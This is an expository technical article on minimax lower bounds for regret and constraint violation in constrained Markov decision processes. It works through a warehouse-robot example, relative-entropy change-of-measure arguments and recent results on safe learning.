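# Minimax Lower Bounds on Regret and Constraint Violation in Constrained Markov Decision Processes

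## The learning problem and the ways to count regret and violation

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) models an agent that acts step by step in an uncertain environment, earning reward while it keeps a second total, its cost, under a fixed limit. Engineers and computer scientists use CMDPs when reward alone is a poor guide to good behaviour. For example, a self-driving car should arrive quickly without hitting anything, and a program that bids in advertisement auctions should win customers without exhausting its budget. When the agent knows how its environment works, finding the best course of action is a routine computation. The problem is harder when the agent doesn't know this and must learn by acting, because its mistakes then have real consequences.

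A learner's regret is the total reward it forgoes while learning, and its constraint violation is the total amount by which it exceeds the cost limit. Either is easy to keep small if the other may grow, so lower bounds concern both together. A lower bound proves that every possible algorithm has at least a certain loss on some problem. An upper bound guarantees that one particular algorithm's loss won't exceed a certain amount.

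### A robot with a cost limit

For example, suppose a warehouse robot makes repeated deliveries. Each delivery is an episode of H = 2 steps, one for each aisle the robot crosses. An aisle is in one of S = 2 states, clear or crowded, and the robot has A = 2 actions, fast and slow. The first aisle is always clear. If the robot crosses it fast, a loading crew may still be at work in the second aisle, which is crowded with probability 1/2. If the robot crosses the first aisle slowly, the crew has left by the time it reaches the second, which is then clear. Each fast crossing earns a reward of 1 and each slow crossing earns 0. Crossing a crowded aisle fast has a cost of 1, and nothing else has a cost. The expected cost of a delivery must not exceed the threshold b = 1/4.

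A policy π gives the probability of each action at each step and state. Its expected reward per episode is R(π), and its expected cost is C(π). The policy "fast everywhere" has R = 2 and C = 1/2, which exceeds the threshold of 1/4. The policy "fast, but slow in a crowd" has R = 1.5 and C = 0, and is the best deterministic policy within the threshold. If the robot instead drives fast in a crowd with probability 1/2 and slow otherwise, its expected cost is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, exactly the threshold, and its expected reward rises to 1.75. The best feasible policy has to randomise because every deterministic policy either exceeds the threshold or leaves part of the allowed cost unused.

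Constrained problems in general can require a randomized policy, whereas an ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal deterministic one. The essay *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives another two-state example, in which the right probability depends on how often the process starts in each state, so no single policy is best from every starting point. In that example, allowing only deterministic policies can lose as much as the whole difference between the best policy and the worst. Deciding whether any deterministic policy meets a set of constraints is also NP-hard.

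Replacing the constraint with a penalty for each unit of cost does not determine the correct policy, even when the penalty is set correctly. Suppose the robot maximises reward minus penalties. If the penalty is below 1, the robot should always drive fast through crowds, and if it is above 1, it should never do so. The correct penalty is exactly 1, where every coin, fair or biased, gives the same expected reward minus penalties.

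### Occupancy measures and the linear programme

What does determine the policy is a change of variables. The occupancy measure of a policy is the list of numbers qₕ(s, a), each of which is the probability that the agent is in state s at step h and takes action a there. For the robot's best policy the entries that are not zero are

- q₁(clear, fast) = 1
- q₂(clear, fast) = 1/2
- q₂(crowded, fast) = 1/4
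- q₂(crowded, slow) = 1/4

The entries of q for each step sum to 1, so all the entries together sum to H. Expected reward is the sum of each entry times the reward of its state and action, and expected cost is the same sum with costs in place of rewards. Both are therefore linear in q, but not in the action probabilities, which multiply one another along a path.

Not every list of numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy. The probability of being in a state at one step has to equal the probability of arriving there from the step before. Finding the best policy in a known CMDP is then a linear programme, that is, the maximisation of a linear function under linear equations and inequalities. For the robot it reads:

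maximise q₁(clear, fast) + q₂(clear, fast) + q₂(crowded, fast)

subject to

- q₁(clear, fast) + q₁(clear, slow) = 1
- q₂(crowded, fast) + q₂(crowded, slow) = ½ q₁(clear, fast)
- q₂(clear, fast) + q₂(clear, slow) = ½ q₁(clear, fast) + q₁(clear, slow)
- q₂(crowded, fast) ≤ 1/4, and all entries at least 0.

The first line of the constraints fixes the start, the next two describe the movement between aisles, and the last sets the cost limit. We recover the policy by division. In a crowd, the robot drives fast with probability 1/4 ÷ 1/2 = 1/2.

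The programme also limits how much randomness is necessary. If a linear programme has a solution, it has one at a corner of its feasible region, and a corner has no more nonzero entries than there are binding equations. The robot has four equations, one for movement in each of its three situations and one for the cost limit, and its solution has four nonzero entries. Each situation that occurs has at least one of these entries, which leaves only one extra, so the robot randomises in at most one situation. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* has the corresponding theorem for long-run average reward: an agent with *K* constraints never needs to randomise in more than *K* states. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* has a similar count for discounted reward.

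Linearity also means that if the robot tosses a coin before a delivery to choose which of two policies to follow for the whole episode, its occupancy measure is the average of the two policies' measures. Some single policy has exactly that occupancy measure. A half-and-half mixture of "fast everywhere" and "slow in a crowd" has the same expected reward and cost as the best feasible policy.

### What the learner sees

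Now suppose the robot does not know how often the crew is in the way or what its actions cost. In the standard version of the problem, the learner knows only the states, the actions, the number of steps and the threshold. Before each of K episodes, it picks a policy based on what it has seen so far. It then observes the states it passes through and the rewards and costs of the actions it takes, usually with noise. Under this bandit feedback, a robot that slows down in every crowd learns nothing about what driving fast there would have cost.

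These terms vary between papers, so one has to check them before comparing results. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Li and Yang (2026) treat the reward and cost functions as known, so only the transition probabilities must be learnt, but they add that their results extend to unknown functions. In *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs*, Yu, Wei and Lee (2026) let an adversary change both functions from episode to episode, but reveal them in full after each episode. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) combines adversarial losses with costs from a fixed unknown distribution, under bandit feedback. When rewards change, the benchmark is the best single feasible policy in hindsight.

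### Regret, and three ways to count violation

Let π⋆ be the best feasible policy and πₖ the policy that the learner plays in episode k. With [x]₊ standing for the larger of x and 0, the main totals are:

- Regret: Σₖ (R(π⋆) − R(πₖ))
- Signed violation: Σₖ (C(πₖ) − b)
- Positive violation: Σₖ [C(πₖ) − b]₊

Positive regret is the same sum as regret, but with each negative term replaced by zero. Much of the literature calls the signed totals "weak" and the positive ones "strong". If there are several constraints, violation means the largest violation among them.

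The strictest demand is per-episode safety. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all K policies in the run have expected cost at or below the threshold, where δ is a small failure probability that the user chooses. Allowing for failure is difficult to avoid, because the learner estimates costs from random samples, which can be misleading. The word "hard" has two meanings in these papers. Zuo and Stradi use "hard constraints" for per-episode safety, whereas Yu and colleagues use "hard constraint violation" for the positive sum.

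The difference between the signed and the positive sum is easiest to see when the robot alternates between two policies. It drives fast everywhere on odd-numbered deliveries, with reward 2 and cost 1/2, and slows down in every crowd on even-numbered ones, with reward 1.5 and cost 0. Each pair of deliveries has an average reward of 1.75 and an average cost of 1/4, the same as the best feasible policy. Its regret and signed violation are therefore zero after every pair, even though it breaks the limit on every odd-numbered delivery. The table compares alternating with following each of the two policies alone, for an even number K of deliveries.

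| Total after K deliveries | Fast everywhere | Alternating | Slow in every crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | −K/4 | 0 | K/4 |
| Positive regret | 0 | K/8 | K/4 |
| Signed violation | K/4 | 0 | −K/4 |
| Positive violation | K/4 | K/8 | 0 |
| Safe in every episode | no | no | yes |

*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) drew attention to this cancellation, and *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) traces it to a common family of algorithms that adjust a weight on cost as they learn. These algorithms tend to oscillate around the right weight. This is harmful in the robot example because the best response is to drive fast through every crowd when the weight is slightly below 1, and never to do so when it is slightly above 1.

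A bound on positive violation also bounds signed violation, but the converse fails. Whether one needs a bound on positive violation depends on the harm. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) gives the example of automated anaesthesia, where a few severe breaches may do irreversible damage. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) observes that a car cannot make up for a crash by driving carefully afterwards. For an electricity budget, the signed sum seems reasonable, since a cheap day offsets an expensive one. The signed sum is also adequate if only the final policy matters. For example, a policy that picks one of the alternating robot's past policies at random and follows it for a whole delivery is optimal and feasible.

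The positive sum still averages over the possible runs of each policy, because C(π) is an expectation. The robot's best policy drives fast through a crowd on a quarter of its deliveries, and each of those has a realised cost of 1, four times the threshold, yet its positive violation is zero. If the alternating robot chose between its two policies by tossing a fair coin before each delivery, instead of taking turns, its positive violation would fall from K/8 to zero, with the same expected number of fast drives through crowds. Per-episode safety also restricts only the expected cost of each policy, so individual runs can still exceed the threshold.

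### Slater slack and the baseline margin

The Slater slack ζ measures how much room the constraint leaves. It is the largest value of b − C(π) over all policies π, which is the gap between the threshold b and the lowest expected cost any policy can achieve. The robot can reduce its expected cost to 0, so ζ = 1/4. Slater's condition is the assumption that ζ > 0. The guarantees of Yu and colleagues, which allow some violation, hold without it.

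The slack also limits how much reward a policy can gain by violating the constraint. Suppose a policy π exceeds the threshold by e. A mixture that plays the most cautious policy with probability e/(e + ζ), and π otherwise, meets the threshold, so its reward is at most R(π⋆). Since rewards per episode lie between 0 and H, π can beat π⋆ by at most He/(e + ζ), which is less than He/ζ. Summed over episodes, positive regret is therefore at most regret plus H/ζ times positive violation. When rewards are fixed and every policy is feasible, regret and positive regret are equal.

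The slack is a property of the environment, and the learner need not know which policy attains it. To be safe from the first episode, however, the learner needs a baseline policy that it knows to be safe. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, cite an earlier proof that without further assumptions no algorithm can combine per-episode safety with regret that grows more slowly than K, even in problems with a single state. They justify assuming a known baseline by arguing that many applications have a "do-nothing" policy that violates no constraint.

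The baseline margin d is how far below the threshold the learner knows the baseline's cost to be. Suppose the robot's baseline is to drive slowly everywhere. Its true cost is 0, but if the operator can guarantee only that the cost is at most 0.2, the margin is d = 0.05. No policy's cost is more than ζ below the threshold, so d is at most ζ, and in this example it is one fifth of ζ.

That factor of five affects how often the robot can explore. Suppose it wants to try "fast everywhere", whose cost exceeds the threshold by 1/4, and meets the constraint on average by choosing at random between this policy and the baseline. With d = 0.05, it has to choose the baseline with probability 0.25/(0.25 + 0.05) = 5/6. With a margin equal to the full slack, a probability of 1/2 would be enough. The robot with the smaller margin can therefore explore on one delivery in six instead of one in two, and it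 loses reward on the others.

Both quantities are measured in cost per episode, which can be as large as H. A slack of 1/4 is therefore 1/8 of the maximum when H = 2 but only 1/800 when H = 200. For this reason, Zuo and Stradi divide by H when they compare their bounds with results for one-step problems.

### Minimax with two totals

When performance is measured by a single total, the minimax regret for a class of problems, for instance all those with given K, H, S and A, is the smallest worst-case regret that any algorithm can achieve over the class. The worst problem for an algorithm may depend on K, so a minimax bound of order √K does not imply that regret on one fixed problem keeps growing like √K as K increases.

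One algorithm may have less regret but more violation than another, so there is no single best value for the two totals. One can instead fix an allowance v for violation and find the smallest worst-case regret among algorithms whose violation stays within v on every problem in the class. This smallest regret cannot increase as v grows, because more algorithms qualify. Plotting it against v gives a curve, and a lower bound is a proof that no algorithm lies below some part of that curve.

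A lower bound needs the words "on every problem" because an algorithm that plays the robot's best policy from the first delivery has no regret and no violation in the warehouse above. In a second warehouse, where a fast robot finds a crowd with probability 3/4, the same policy has an expected cost of 3/8 and violates the limit every time. Lower-bound proofs use pairs of problems like these, which the learner cannot tell apart without taking some risk or giving up some reward. The theorem of Zuo and Stradi has this form. If, on every problem with margins d and ζ, an algorithm is safe in all episodes with high probability, then on at least one of those problems it has large regret with constant probability.

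An upper and a lower bound match if they agree in the quantities under discussion, up to constant and logarithmic factors. For Zuo and Stradi, those quantities are K, d and ζ. Their hard problems have one step, one constraint and three actions, so the match does not establish the best dependence on H, S or A. The two bounds must also count violation the same way. Any algorithm with positive violation at most v also has signed violation at most v, so a lower bound for signed violation also applies to positive violation, while an algorithm's guarantee for positive violation also holds for signed violation.

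A learner that ignores the constraint is at one end of the curve. Stradi and colleagues note that the standard algorithms for unconstrained problems would have regret that grows more slowly than K, but violation proportional to K. In the warehouse, such a learner settles on driving fast everywhere and exceeds the limit by 1/4 per delivery. A learner that always plays its baseline is at the other end. The robot that crawls through every aisle never breaks the limit, but it loses 1.75 in reward on every delivery. If the threshold were 1/2 instead of 1/4, driving fast everywhere would be feasible, and the constraint would not affect which policy is best. A learner would still lose some reward while finding out which actions earn the most reward.

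## The least regret possible even without a constraint

Even without a constraint, a learner loses reward because it can't quickly tell apart two environments that differ only slightly. Lower-bound proofs quantify this loss by measuring how much the data from the two environments differ. If the difference is small, the learner must behave almost the same way in both. If the behaviour that suits one environment loses a lot of reward in the other, the learner does badly in at least one of them.

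### Relative entropy and Pinsker's inequality

Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads with probability 0.6. A head is 0.5/0.6 times as likely under the fair coin as under the biased one, and a tail is 0.5/0.4 times as likely. The natural logarithms of these ratios are −0.18 and 0.22. If the coin is in fact fair, their average is about 0.02 per toss, which is the average evidence that one toss gives in favour of the truth. Statisticians call this average the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, of the two coins. For two distributions P and Q over outcomes x, it is

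KL(P, Q) = Σₓ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)).

It is zero if P and Q are identical, and positive otherwise. For coins with probabilities p and q of heads, *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives the bounds

2(p − q)² ≤ KL ≤ (p − q)²/(q(1 − q)).

Halving the gap between the heads probabilities of two nearly fair coins divides the relative entropy by about four. If one coin is fair and the other lands heads with probability 1/2 + ε, the relative entropy is at most 4ε² for any ε up to 1/4.

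Relative entropy adds up over independent observations, so ten tosses of the coin above have a relative entropy of 0.204. Pinsker's inequality converts this total into a limit on behaviour. For every event E,

|P(E) − Q(E)| ≤ √(KL(P, Q)/2).

For ten tosses, the right-hand side is 0.32. The event "at least six heads" has probability 0.38 with the fair coin and 0.63 with the biased one, a difference of 0.25. The inequality applies to any event that depends on the data, including a learner's next decision. Once the relative entropy reaches 2, the inequality holds trivially, because no two probabilities differ by more than 1. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives another bound for that range. If the relative entropy is at most β, any rule for guessing which of two distributions produced the data errs with probability at least e^(−β)/4 under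 at least one of them.

Unlike someone tossing a coin, a learner chooses what to observe. Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, account for this by writing the relative entropy of everything the learner sees as a sum over actions. Each term is the expected number of times the learner takes that action in the first problem, multiplied by the relative entropy of a single outcome. The learner's random choices add nothing to the sum, because it follows the same rule in both problems. Actions with the same outcome distribution in both problems also add nothing.

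### Two routes and K deliveries

Suppose the warehouse robot now chooses once per delivery between a left and a right route. It earns 1 if the parcel arrives on time and 0 otherwise. This one-step problem is a multi-armed bandit. Consider two versions of it. A parcel sent left arrives on time with probability 1/2 + ε/2 in both. A parcel sent right arrives on time with probability 1/2 in problem one and 1/2 + ε in problem two. The robot should therefore go left in problem one and right in problem two, and a wrong choice in either lowers its expected reward by ε/2.

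Let E be the event that the robot goes right on more than half of its K deliveries. In problem one, its regret is at least εK/4 if E happens. In problem two, its regret is at least εK/4 if E does not happen. The two expected regrets therefore sum to at least

(εK/4) × (P₁(E) + 1 − P₂(E)),

where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities in the two problems. Only the right route distinguishes the problems, and the robot takes it at most K times, so the relative entropy is at most 4ε²K. By Pinsker's inequality, P₁(E) and P₂(E) differ by at most ε√(2K), and the sum of the regrets is at least

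(εK/4) × (1 − ε√(2K)).

The parameter ε can be chosen freely. Setting it to 1/(2√(2K)) makes the last bracket 1/2 and the sum √K/(16√2). The robot's expected regret is therefore at least half that sum, or about √K/45, in at least one of the problems.

The proof uses this value of ε because the robot could detect a gap between the routes much larger than 1/√K and stop making mistakes, while mistakes would add little regret if the gap were much smaller. K deliveries are barely enough to detect a gap of 1/√K, and K mistakes of that size add up to a regret of √K.

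Transferring a statement about the learner from one problem to another in this way is called a change of measure. Zuo and Stradi's lower bound for safe learners relies on the same step.

The √K lower bound can't be raised much, because a simple strategy nearly achieves it. In this strategy, described in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), a robot alternates between the routes until its confidence intervals for them no longer overlap, then keeps to the better one. If the intervals still overlap after t deliveries, the gap is at most of order √(ln K/t), so the regret so far is at most of order √(t ln K). The book also shows that the strategy has regret of order (ln K)/Δ when the gap is a fixed Δ. The √K lower bound comes from problems whose gap shrinks as K grows.

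More actions make the search longer. Suppose one of N routes is on time with probability 1/2 + ε and the others with probability 1/2. The robot can try each route only about K/N times, so the smallest gap it can detect rises to about √(N/K). Its regret rises to K × √(N/K) = √(NK). Garivier and colleagues rederive the precise result that the worst-case regret with N actions is at least 1/20 of the smaller of √(NK) and K.

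### One good choice hidden among HSA

In an episodic MDP the corresponding floor is Ω(√(SAH³K)), provided the transition probabilities may differ from step to step. Jin, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, stated this bound and sketched an argument for it. Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, then gave a full proof. Their hard problems are MDPs that behave like a bandit with about HSA actions. An episode runs as follows:

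1. The agent starts in a waiting state and chooses when to leave, with W possible departure times.
2. It then enters a tree with m levels. Each action leads to a different branch, and the agent ends up at one of L leaves.
3. At the leaf it takes one of A actions, which leads to a good state or a bad state, normally with probability 1/2 each.
4. It stays in that state until the episode ends. The good state pays 1 per step and the bad state pays nothing.

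Rewards are available only in the G = H − W − m steps after the latest possible arrival, so leaving early brings no advantage. In each problem of the family, one combination of departure time, leaf and action leads to the good state with probability 1/2 + ε, while every other combination does so with probability 1/2. The family has one problem for each of the N = W × L × A combinations.

For example, let A = 2, m = 3, W = 4 and H = 12. The tree has 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 states, four of them leaves, and the waiting, good and bad states bring the total to S = 10. There are 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 combinations, and 12 − 4 − 3 = 5 steps that can give reward. The average reward per episode is 5(1/2 + ε) for an agent that knows the right combination and 5/2 for one that always picks a wrong combination.

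The proof follows the two-route argument, with N problems in place of two. Let nᵢ be the number of episodes in which the learner tries combination i. When i is the good combination, every other episode loses Gε, so the expected regret is

Gε(K − Eᵢ[nᵢ]),

where Eᵢ is the expectation in problem i. To show that the learner can't try the right combination often enough in all N problems, Domingues and colleagues add a reference problem in which no combination is better than the rest. With E₀ for the expectation there, the numbers E₀[nᵢ] sum to K, because the learner tries exactly one combination per episode.

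Problem i and the reference problem differ only when the learner tries combination i, so the relative entropy of their data is at most 4ε²E₀[nᵢ]. Pinsker's inequality also applies to the average of any quantity between 0 and 1. Applied to nᵢ/K, it gives

Eᵢ[nᵢ]/K ≤ E₀[nᵢ]/K + ε√(2E₀[nᵢ]).

The next step is to average this over all N problems. The first term on the right averages 1/N. The average of √E₀[nᵢ] is at most √(K/N), by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The average regret over the N problems is therefore at least

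GKε(1 − 1/N − ε√(2K/N)),

and the regret on the worst of them is at least as large. Setting ε to about √(N/K)/(2√2) makes this a constant times G√(NK).

With 32 combinations and K = 3,200 episodes, the best choice of ε is about 0.034. A learner that never tried the good combination would lose 5 × 0.034 × 3,200, or about 548. By the bound, every learner loses at least 265, nearly half that amount, on at least one of the 32 problems.

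### Where each factor comes from

To get the general bound, Domingues and colleagues set W = H/3 and assume that the tree takes up at most another third of the episode, which leaves G at least H/3. At least a quarter of the states are leaves. Substituting these values gives an expected regret of at least √(SAH³K)/(48√6) whenever K is at least HSA.

The H³ under the square root is the product of H², from the reward at stake in one decision, and H, from the number of departure times. The reward at stake is of order H because the agent stays in the good or bad state for the rest of the episode. An action that helps at one step may do nothing at the next, so the learner has to test it separately at each departure time.

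If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, that last factor disappears. Domingues and colleagues adapt their proof by removing the waiting state and starting the agent at the root of the tree. This reduces the number of combinations to about SA but leaves the stake at order H.

| Source of difficulty | Transitions may differ by step | Same transitions at every step |
|---|---|---|
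| Departure times | H/3 | 1 |
| Leaves | order S | order S |
| Actions at a leaf | A | A |
| Combinations, N | order HSA | order SA |
| Reward at stake | order H | order H |
| Lower bound on regret | Ω(√(SAH³K)) | Ω(√(SAH²K)) |

The sketch by Jin and colleagues derives the same powers of H differently. Their agent moves between a state with reward 1 per step and a state with reward 0, switching with probability about 1/H per step. In the zero-reward state, one action raises the chance of returning to the rewarding state by ε. Failing to take that action loses about εH in reward per step, and identifying it takes about 1/(Hε²) visits. If the same action is best at every step, all KH steps provide evidence about it, so the learner can fail to detect an ε of about 1/(H√K), and its regret is of order H√K. If each step has its own best action, only K visits provide evidence about each one. The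 ε that the learner can fail to detect then grows to about 1/√(HK), and the regret grows to H√(HK), which is √(H³K).

The two papers write the bound differently because they define T differently. Jin and colleagues use T for the total number of steps, KH, and write the bound as √(H²SAT), while Domingues and colleagues use T for the number of episodes, K, and write it as √(H³SAT). Both are √(SAH³K) in the notation used here.

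If the horizon H is shorter than about three times log_A S, the agent can't reach all the tree's leaves in time, and Domingues and colleagues have to replace S in the bound by roughly A^(H/3). Chen and colleagues avoid this by replacing the tree with S/2 separate two-state problems, one of which is chosen at random at the start of each episode. Their bound is of order min(√(SAH³K), HK) and holds for every K, with S and H at least 2 and A at least 3. The bound includes HK because no learner can lose more than H per episode, and HK is the smaller term when K is below SAH. The MVP algorithm's regret matches the bound up to logarithmic factors, so the worst-case regret is known up to those factors for unconstrained problems with step-dependent transitions.

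### A constraint that never binds

The bound also holds for CMDPs. Any problem in the family becomes a CMDP if we give every action a cost of 0 and choose any threshold b between 0 and H. Every policy is then feasible, with Slater slack ζ = b, so the best feasible policy is the best policy overall. Regret is therefore unchanged, and some problem in the class still forces an expected regret of order √(SAH³K).

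Since b was arbitrary, this lower bound holds even when the slack is large. It also holds with a good baseline, because every policy in these problems is safe by the full margin ζ. Permission to violate the constraint doesn't help, because there is nothing to gain from violating it here. The least worst-case regret is therefore at least of order √(SAH³K) for every violation allowance v.

The lower bound also holds whether or not the learner knows the reward and cost functions in advance. These functions are the same in every problem in the tree family, so the difficulty comes only from the transition probabilities. The bound therefore applies to the setting of Liu and colleagues as well.

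Domingues and colleagues use the same family to prove that a learner needs at least of order SAH³/η² episodes to return, with high probability, a policy within η of the best one. An algorithm by Liu and colleagues reaches that rate in CMDPs, up to logarithmic factors, when the final policy may also exceed the threshold by η.

### A floor on violation when there is no slack

A symmetric argument gives a lower bound on violation. The derivation below uses the family of MDPs from Domingues and colleagues, whose paper has no constraints and does not contain this result.

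Keep the waiting state, the tree and the hidden combination. Set every reward to 0, and let the bad state have a cost of 1 at each of the G steps on which the good state used to pay. A policy that uses the good combination i with probability x ends in the bad state with probability 1/2 − εx. Its expected cost per episode is

G(1/2 − εx).

The lowest possible cost is G(1/2 − ε), at x = 1. It doesn't depend on which combination is the good one, so all N problems can have the same threshold,

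b = G(1/2 − ε).

The slack is then exactly zero in each of them. A policy is feasible only if it uses the good combination every time, and any other policy exceeds the threshold by Gε(1 − x). Over K episodes, the expected violation in problem i is

Gε(K − Eᵢ[nᵢ]),

which is the expression for regret in the original family. The bound on Eᵢ[nᵢ] depends only on the transitions, which have not changed. Every learner therefore has an expected violation of order √(SAH³K) on at least one of the problems, as long as K is at least HSA. In the example with 32 combinations, the threshold is about 2.33 and the violation is at least 265.

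No policy in these problems has an expected cost below the threshold, so a learner can't offset unsafe episodes with cautious ones. Signed and positive violation are therefore equal, and the lower bound applies to both. The bound holds whatever the regret. If all rewards are 0, every learner has zero regret but still can't avoid the violation. Other rewards would not help, provided they are the same in all N problems and so give no information about the good combination.

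The minimum cost has to be the same across the family, because the learner knows the threshold. If the minimum differed, separate thresholds could reveal which problem the learner faces, while a single threshold would leave some problems with slack or no feasible policy. The two-state family of Chen and colleagues does not meet this requirement as it stands, because one action has a smaller advantage when it is best than the others have when they are best. The reference problem of Domingues and colleagues also has a different minimum, G/2, so no policy is feasible there. This does not affect the proof, which uses the reference problem only to compare data and never counts the violation in it.

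The cost also has to be in the bad state. If it were in the good state, where the rewards used to be, only the special combination would have a higher cost. Almost any policy would then attain the minimum cost of G/2, and a learner could stay within the threshold most of the time without learning anything.

A small slack ζ weakens the lower bound on violation but does not remove it. Raising the threshold by ζ lowers the violation by ζ per episode, so the bound in the example becomes 265 − 3,200ζ, which stays above half its original value for slack up to about 0.04. In general, the bound keeps its order as long as ζ is below a small constant times √(SAH³/K), which shrinks as the number of episodes K grows. For a fixed positive slack and a large enough K, the argument gives no lower bound on violation, and a learner can then reduce its violation by giving up reward.

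## Why keeping violation low raises regret

When the constraint leaves some slack, a learner can reduce its violation by acting more cautiously, but this lowers its reward. Stradi and colleagues proved a lower bound on the resulting regret using two CMDPs, each with one state and one constraint, whose costs differ only slightly. If an algorithm's violation on the first grows more slowly than √K with probability at least 1 − nδ, for some constant n, its regret on the second is Ω(√K/ζ) with probability 3/4 − nδ, where ζ is the slack. Halving the slack doubles this bound but does not change the ordinary √K lower bound.

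Zuo and Stradi later gave a sharper version of the proof, in which the learner also has a baseline policy with its own margin d.

### Two warehouses that look alike

Suppose the warehouse robot chooses one of three routes for each delivery. A delivery has cost 1 if the robot blocks a loading crew and 0 otherwise, and the expected cost must not exceed b = 1/2. The short route earns 1/2 more reward than the other two. The usual route is the baseline, with a fixed cost of 1/2 − d, and the detour has the lowest expected cost. The robot may be in a busy warehouse or a quiet one, which differ only in how often the short route blocks a crew.

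| | Short route | Usual route | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected cost in the busy warehouse | 1/2 + ε | 1/2 − d | 1/2 − ζ |
| Expected cost in the quiet warehouse | 1/2 | 1/2 − d | 1/2 − ζ |

The slack is ζ in both warehouses because the detour is the most cautious choice in each. In the quiet warehouse, the robot should always take the short route, which uses exactly the full allowance. In the busy warehouse, always taking the short route exceeds the limit by ε per delivery, so the robot has to take another route sometimes.

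Zuo and Stradi set ε = 1/(8√K), which is 0.000125 for K = 1,000,000 deliveries. A robot that always takes the short route then blocks 125 more crews on average in the busy warehouse than in the quiet one. The number of blocked crews has a standard deviation of about 500, so even the full record of a million deliveries is weak evidence of which warehouse the robot is in.

### From caution in one warehouse to regret in the other

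Let wₖ be the probability that the robot avoids the short route on delivery k. In the busy warehouse, the short route raises the expected cost above the threshold by ε, and the detour lowers it by ζ. The usual route lowers it by only d, which is at most ζ. The excess on delivery k is therefore at least

ε(1 − wₖ) − ζwₖ = ε − (ε + ζ)wₖ.

If the delivery is safe, this is at most zero, so wₖ is at least ε/(ε + ζ). With ζ = 0.1, the robot has to avoid the short route about once in 801 deliveries. Write W for the sum of all the wₖ. A learner that is safe throughout the run with probability at least 1 − δ must have

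W ≥ Kε/(ε + ζ)

with at least that probability. In the example the right-hand side is about 1,248.

A change of measure extends the bound on W to the quiet warehouse. The warehouses differ only on the short route, and each trip along it adds at most 4ε² to the relative entropy, so the total is at most 4Kε² = 1/16. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event differs between the warehouses by at most √(1/32) ≈ 0.18, which Zuo and Stradi round up to 1/4. In the quiet warehouse, W is therefore also at least Kε/(ε + ζ) with probability at least 3/4 − δ.

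There the caution is wasted. The short route is within the limit, and each delivery by another route loses 1/2, so regret is exactly W/2. With probability at least 3/4 − δ,

regret ≥ Kε/(2(ε + ζ)).

For a million deliveries and a slack of 0.1, this is about 624.

To get the simpler form in their theorem, Zuo and Stradi assume that K is at least 1/(dζ). Since d is at most ζ, it follows that √K is at least 1/ζ and that ε is at most ζ/8. Replacing ε + ζ by 2ζ then gives

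regret ≥ √K/(32ζ).

The bound is 312.5 in the example, about half the more exact figure. Using ε + ζ ≤ 9ζ/8 instead would improve it to √K/(18ζ).

In the two-route bandit of the previous section, the robot lost an amount proportional to ε on each delivery because it didn't know which problem it faced. Here the robot has to offset a possible excess of ε by taking the detour with probability about ε/ζ. It loses 1/2 on each detour, so it loses about ε/(2ζ) per delivery. Since ε is still of order 1/√K, the total loss is of order √K/ζ.

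The lower bound on regret is large when the slack is small. When the slack ζ is 1/√K, the smallest the theorem allows for K deliveries, and d = ζ, the regret is at least K/18.

Rewards in this construction are fixed and identical in both warehouses, so the bound doesn't depend on an adversary, even though both papers study adversarial losses. It would hold even if the learner knew every reward, and the costs of the usual route and the detour, before the first delivery. A better baseline doesn't help either, because the bound is the same when d = ζ. Zuo and Stradi's full theorem has a second term, 1/(dζ), which does depend on the baseline. Their algorithm, MA-OPS, matches both terms in K, d and ζ up to logarithms.

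### The original proof

The proof by Stradi and colleagues has the same structure but uses two actions instead of three and a larger ε, √2/(4√K). Two of its steps need small corrections.

The first concerns violation. Contrary to the proof, a total violation that grows more slowly than √K doesn't force the learner to play the cautious action with some minimum probability in every episode. Skipping that action in one episode adds only ε to the total violation, and ε is tiny. Slow growth does imply the required amount of caution in the sum over episodes, and the rest of the argument uses only the sum.

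The second concerns the relative entropy, which the proof bounds by Kε². A coin that lands heads with probability 1/2 + ε has a relative entropy of at least 2ε² per toss from a fair one, so this bound is too small for a learner that nearly always plays the good action. If the bound is 4ε² per toss instead, the guaranteed probability falls from 3/4 − nδ to 1/2 − nδ. The order √K/ζ does not change, and the smaller ε that Zuo and Stradi use restores the 3/4.

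### What a violation budget saves

Zuo and Stradi's proof covers learners that are safe in every episode. The derivation below extends it to learners that may exceed the limit by a total of v.

Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's signed violation in the busy warehouse is at most v. Adding up the excess over all K deliveries gives a signed violation of at least

Kε − (ε + ζ)W.

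Since this can't exceed v,

W ≥ (Kε − v)/(ε + ζ).

The change of measure works as before, because the relative entropy doesn't depend on v. In the quiet warehouse, with probability at least 3/4 − δ,

regret ≥ (Kε − v)/(2(ε + ζ)).

This is a straight line that falls as the budget grows. For K = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.000125, it gives these values:

| Slack ζ | Regret at v = 0 | Regret at v = 62.5 | Regret at v = 125 |
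|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 624 | 312 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 6,173 | 3,086 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 55,556 | 27,778 | 0 |

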